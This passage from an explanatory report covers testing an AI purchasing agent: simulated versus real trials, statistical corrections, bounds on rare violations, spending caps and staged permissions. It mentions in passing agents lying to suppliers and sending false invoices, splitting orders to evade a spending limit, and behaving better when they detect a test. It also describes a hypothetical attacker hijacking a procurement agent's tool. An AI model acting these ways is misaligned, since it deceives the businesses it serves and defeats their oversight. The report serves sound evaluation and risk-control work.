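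Our company can use the same method for its own agent. Suppose the agent attempts 200 orders on suppliers' live sites, places 120 correctly and gets 20 wrong. On the other 60, the site blocks it or doesn't state the full cost. The completion rate is 60%, compared with 90% in the mock store. But of the 140 orders the agent could decide, it got 120 right, or 86%. If it had been able to decide the other 60, its accuracy on all 200 would be between 60% (all 60 wrong) and 90% (all 60 right). Most of the apparent decline may therefore come from the sites, and a better model wouldn't fix that part. If the agent stopped because it couldn't confirm that an order was within the $200 limit, it did the right thing, and the company should record that separately from a mistake.

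A live purchase also leaves less evidence than a simulated one. A simulation's tester has a complete log of what every party offered, but on the four merchants' sites, the only evidence of the terms before payment was the agent's own record of what it read. If the supplier later disputes those terms, the company may have no independent way to tell whether its agent misread the page.

Deployed agents have begun to produce field data, but much of what de Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite concerns access and traffic. User-triggered automated visits grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. In March 2026, one large assistant scaled back in-chat checkout and sent shoppers back to merchants' own sites. Neither fact shows how often agents make wrong purchases. Payment processors are better placed to measure this because they can match an agent's transactions with disputes and refunds.

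### Which simulated findings have a real counterpart

The trials support some simulated findings directly, support others only loosely and leave several untested:

| Simulated finding | Evidence from the real trials |
|---|---|
| Agents lose track of the facts in long runs | Project Vend showed this in 2025, with models that Anthropic has since replaced |
| Stronger models get better prices | Project Deal found a difference of about $2.50 per item |
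| Agents deceive others to make money | Qwen 3.8 sent false invoices, which is a related fault but not the same as lying in a negotiation |
| Agents form price cartels | None, because the shops didn't compete with other agents' shops nearby |
| Agents favour the first offer | None, because Project Deal tested models and instructions, not the order of offers |
| The best simulated shopkeeper makes the most profit | No real test, because no trial ran the same models with the same tools in both settings |

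The cartels and the preference for first offers may still occur in real markets, since none of these trials could have revealed them. Lying to suppliers, where the simulated and real results match most loosely, matters more for our company because its agent will write to suppliers. Several current models have lied to simulated suppliers, and no trial has yet measured how often an agent lies to a real wholesaler.

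## Combining simulated runs with a small real trial

Our company can run thousands of simulated orders cheaply, but they may all be wrong in the same direction. Real orders don't have this problem, but each one costs money and takes an employee's time. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of data.

### Correcting the simulated average

Angelopoulos and several colleagues introduced the method in 2023 for researchers who have many cheap predictions from a model and a few careful measurements. For a purchasing agent, the simulated results serve as the predictions and the real orders as the measurements. The company runs many tasks only in the simulation and a smaller, shared set both in the simulation and for real, then calculates

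```
corrected rate = simulated rate on the many tasks
               + (real rate − simulated rate) on the shared tasks
```

The figures in this example are invented. The agent gets 76% of 2,000 simulated orders right. On another 200 orders, it gets 72% right in the simulation and 60% right in the real trial. The corrected rate is 76 + (60 − 72) = 64%. This is higher than 60% because the 200 orders were harder than the 2,000, at least in the simulation, so the real rate on them probably understates how well the agent would do in general.

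The value of the simulation depends on how well it predicts the result of each order. Both of these outcomes fit the 72% and the 60%:

| Result on the 200 shared orders | Close match | Loose match |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both | 117 | 100 |
| Right only in the simulation | 27 | 44 |
| Right only for real | 3 | 20 |
| Wrong in both | 53 | 36 |
| Correlation | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The correction is −12 points either way, but the loose match makes it less certain because the two results disagree on 64 orders instead of 30. The standard error is

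```
√( variance of (real − simulated) / 200  +  variance of simulated / 2,000 )
```

The standard error is 2.8 percentage points with the close match and 4.0 with the loose one, compared with 3.5 for the 200 real orders alone. The company would therefore do better to ignore the simulation if the match is loose. With these figures, the simple correction helps only if the correlation is above about 0.5.

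Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by adding a weight w, which the company calculates from its own data:

```
tuned rate = real rate on the shared tasks
           + w × (simulated rate on the many tasks − simulated rate on the shared tasks)

w = covariance of real and simulated results
    / [ (1 + shared tasks / many tasks) × variance of simulated results ]
```

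A weight of 0 ignores the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives the simple correction. Here the weights are about 0.76 and 0.33:

| Correlation | Real orders only | Simple correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60% ± 3.5 | 64% ± 2.8 | 63% ± 2.6 |
| 0.3 | 60% ± 3.5 | 64% ± 4.0 | 61% ± 3.3 |

The ± figures are standard errors. With large samples, the tuned version is at least as precise as the real orders alone, but the weight is uncertain when samples are small. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) recommends at least 50 real results for ordinary confidence intervals and a bootstrap method for fewer.

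At a correlation of 0.7, the tuned estimate is as precise as one from about 360 real orders. Running a million simulated orders instead of 2,000 would raise that figure only to about 390, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 real orders.

### Where researchers have used the method

No one seems to have published a purchasing-agent test that corrects results from simulated customers this way, and the closest match comes from robotics. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites many applications of the method to AI evaluation, but these mostly combine AI judges' verdicts with human feedback.

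Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, had a robot arm pick up toy kitchen items, both in reality and in a physics simulator. With 60 paired trials and a correlation of 0.72 between real and simulated results, using the simulator reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25%. When they tested a second control program from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. Without the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator saved no real trials. It had evidently reproduced how hard that position was, but not which items would cause trouble at the others.

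The same could happen to our company. If its simulation reflects only that orders with ambiguous part numbers are harder than plain reorders, its results may correlate well with the real ones overall but add nothing to what the real orders show about either kind. To improve the match, Badithela and colleagues ran 20 simulations from slightly different positions for each real starting position and averaged the results. The company could similarly run each shared order several times in the simulation and average the results.

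In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned version to a coding agent with 15,000 users. A model predicted how satisfied users were in sessions they hadn't rated. The predictions narrowed the confidence intervals by nearly 40% on average, about as much as collecting nearly three times as many ratings would have.

### The real orders have to be a fair sample

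The correction assumes that the shared tasks and the many simulated tasks come from the same population, and that this population resembles the orders the agent will receive. In Chen and colleagues' study, users rated only about 5% of interactions, and the rated sessions contained more user messages than the unrated ones. If users who write more also judge the agent differently, the correction will be wrong for other users.

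If a cautious company tries only easy orders with real money, the trial could miss most of the simulation's error. In the earlier example with simulated employees, the simulation overstated the agent's success rate by 2 percentage points on plain reorders and 23 points on ambiguous orders. A real trial of plain reorders alone would correct the simulated average from 90.5% to 88.5%, still 10.5 points above the true rate of 78%.

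To choose which orders to run both in simulation and for real, the company should draw at random from a list of its orders from the past year, as *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) does with robot trials. It shouldn't choose the next real order based on how the last one went, because the standard formulas assume that earlier results don't influence the selection. If the gap between real and simulated results differs between kinds of order, the company can correct each kind separately, but then each kind needs at least about 50 real results.

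A correction may also fail when the company changes a rule. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, examined 417 tests in which the website Upworthy showed some readers a headline phrased as a question and others one that wasn't. Questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini predicted a drop only 39% as large, and the two best corrections raised this to 62% and 68%. The paper describes the gap as closed because chance could explain the remaining difference, but the corrected estimates are still about a third too small.

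Persson and colleagues warn that a correction that worked for past changes may fail for a new one, and that only new human data can show whether it does. To learn whether stating the full cost before paying reduces wrong orders, our company needs some real orders with the rule and some without it.

### Failures too rare to average

This method is little help with rare violations, such as splitting an order to get around the $200 limit. If the agent never does so in either set of orders, the formula gives a rate of zero with a standard error of zero, which looks like certainty. The company needs an upper bound instead. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

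```
highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3 / n
```

After 300 runs without a violation, the rate is probably below 1%. At eight orders a week, a rate of 1% would still mean about four violations a year. The company would need about 3,000 runs without a violation to conclude that the rate is probably below 0.1%.

The company can still show that the rate is below 1% after a violation, but it needs more runs. It needs 299 runs with no violations, 473 with one or 628 with two. It should fix the number of runs in advance, because a tester who keeps adding runs until the results look good will eventually get a misleading result.

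The bound on the violation rate applies only to the conditions in the simulation. It doesn't account for suppliers or temptations that the simulation leaves out, or for an agent that behaves better because it detects signs of a test. The simulated runs also have to use different orders rather than repeat one. If the company has 200 real orders without a violation, the bound for real conditions is 3/200 = 1.5%, however many clean simulated runs it has.

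### From a failure rate to a spending limit

Whether an employee should approve each order depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that approving an order costs $2 in employee time and a wrong order costs $25 in postage and staff time to return. Without approval, the agent with a corrected success rate of 63% would cost an average of 0.37 × $25 = $9.25 per order in returns. This is more than the $2 cost of approval, so the company should keep approving the agent's orders.

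Now suppose a later version gets only 4% of orders wrong in this way. Some mistakes are worse, because the company can't get its money back from a fraudulent seller or for a custom-made item. The expected loss is

```
expected loss per order = rate of returnable mistakes × cost of a return
                        + rate of unrecoverable purchases × value of the order
```

Returns now cost 0.04 × $25 = $1 per order. Dropping the approval step saves $2, so the company comes out ahead as long as unrecoverable purchases cost less than the remaining $1. The spending limit is therefore $1 divided by their rate. If the company has never seen one, it can use the upper bound:

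| Evidence without an unrecoverable purchase | Highest plausible rate | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| 200 real orders | 1.5% | $67 |
| 300 simulated orders | 1.0% | $100 |
| 600 simulated orders | 0.5% | $200 |

By this calculation, the proposed limit of $200 requires about 600 clean runs and a simulation that the company trusts to include the ways of permanently losing money. The calculation is cautious because it uses the highest plausible rate and assumes that the employee would have caught every mistake. An employee who missed some mistakes would prevent fewer losses, so dropping the approval step would cost less and the limit could be higher.

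Expected cost also doesn't account for many orders going wrong at once. An agent stuck in a loop could place 50 orders of $199 each, so the company also needs a cap on total spending. If someone reviews the purchases every Friday and the company can afford to lose $600, the cap should be $600 a week. The payment card should enforce both limits, since an agent can fail to follow an instruction.

### Four stages of permission

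Official guidance from 2026 recommends giving agents permissions gradually. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Singapore's government framework asks organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and tools and to define when a person must approve its actions, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework also covers testing before deployment, and Conventus Law's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems* lists task execution, policy compliance and accurate tool use as things to test before a gradual rollout.

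Our company could apply this advice in four stages. The thresholds are illustrative and follow from the invented costs above, not from the official guidance:

| What the agent may do | What opens the stage | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend products | Simulated tests with a checked scorer and no unexplained violations | Employees choose better without it |
| Fill the cart for an employee to approve | At least 50 recommendations, covering every kind of order, that employees mostly accept | The agent tries to pay without approval |
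| Buy alone up to $65 | 200 real orders with no violation or unrecoverable purchase, and a corrected rate of returnable mistakes of about 4% | One violation, or five wrong orders in the last 50 |
| Buy alone up to $200 | 600 clean orders and actual losses no higher than forecast | The same, or losses above the forecast |

The approval stage can also serve as the small real trial. The employee records whether each order was right, including mistakes caught before the order went through, and the company later runs the same orders in the simulation to get the paired results needed for the correction. At eight orders a week, 200 orders take about six months and 600 take nearly a year and a half. A company that wants the $200 limit sooner has to rely partly on simulated runs, and should say so when it makes the decision.

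This trial works only if employees check the orders. IMDA, the agency that developed Singapore's framework, warns in Computer Weekly that people tend to trust an automated system too much once it has performed reliably. The company can test for this by adding 20 deliberately wrong orders to the queue over a few months. If employees approve eight of them, the records of the other orders aren't reliable either, and the agent should not advance on that evidence.

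The rule about five wrong orders in 50 is a compromise. An agent whose error rate is still 4% has about a 5% chance of triggering it in any set of 50. If the rate has risen to 10%, the chance is 57%, and at 20% it is 98%. A collapse would therefore trigger the rule quickly, but a moderate decline may go undetected for months. A single violation such as splitting an order should close the stage immediately, because waiting for a second one could be expensive.

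Different kinds of orders can be at different stages. If the agent has a high pass^8 on plain reorders, it could place those without approval while an employee still approves orders with ambiguous part numbers.

### When to test again

Test results apply to a particular model, scaffold, set of stores and group of users, and a change in any of these requires a new test. A model update can change an agent's behavior even if the model's name stays almost the same. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) introduced a mock store called ACES, in which one model's position bias flipped after an update. The company should ask its vendor to announce updates in advance, or to let it stay on a fixed version until it has finished testing.

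The 12-point gap between simulated and real results applies to one agent with one set of simulated employees, so a correction based on it doesn't carry over to a new agent. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) explains how a simulator built from old conversations can mislead. The recorded customers may have been frustrated because the old agent gave unhelpful answers. A simulator that copies their frustration will respond to a better agent as if it had made the same mistakes. Changing the simulated user also requires a new correction, because that change alone moved an agent's average score by 15 points in Jain and Sandhu's test.

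What the company needs to repeat depends on the change:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | All simulated tests, including those for rare violations, and at least 50 paired real orders |
| New prompt, tool or other part of the scaffold | The same, because it can change behaviour as much as a new model can |
| New store or supplier | Real orders there, with approval, until the company knows whether the agent can read the full cost |
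| New kind of user, such as a branch office abroad | A comparison of simulated and real users from that group |
| New simulated user | The paired runs, using the real results the company already has |

Fifty paired orders are enough to detect only large changes in the gap between simulation and reality. When the two match closely, the margin of error on the gap is about 10 points, so the company would probably detect an increase from 12 points to 25 but would probably miss an increase from 12 to 16. Until it has more pairs, the company should send the agent back to the approval stage after a major update.

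The company should review the agent's access at the same time. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. Its owner checks its permissions only when it is deployed, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and is able to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.
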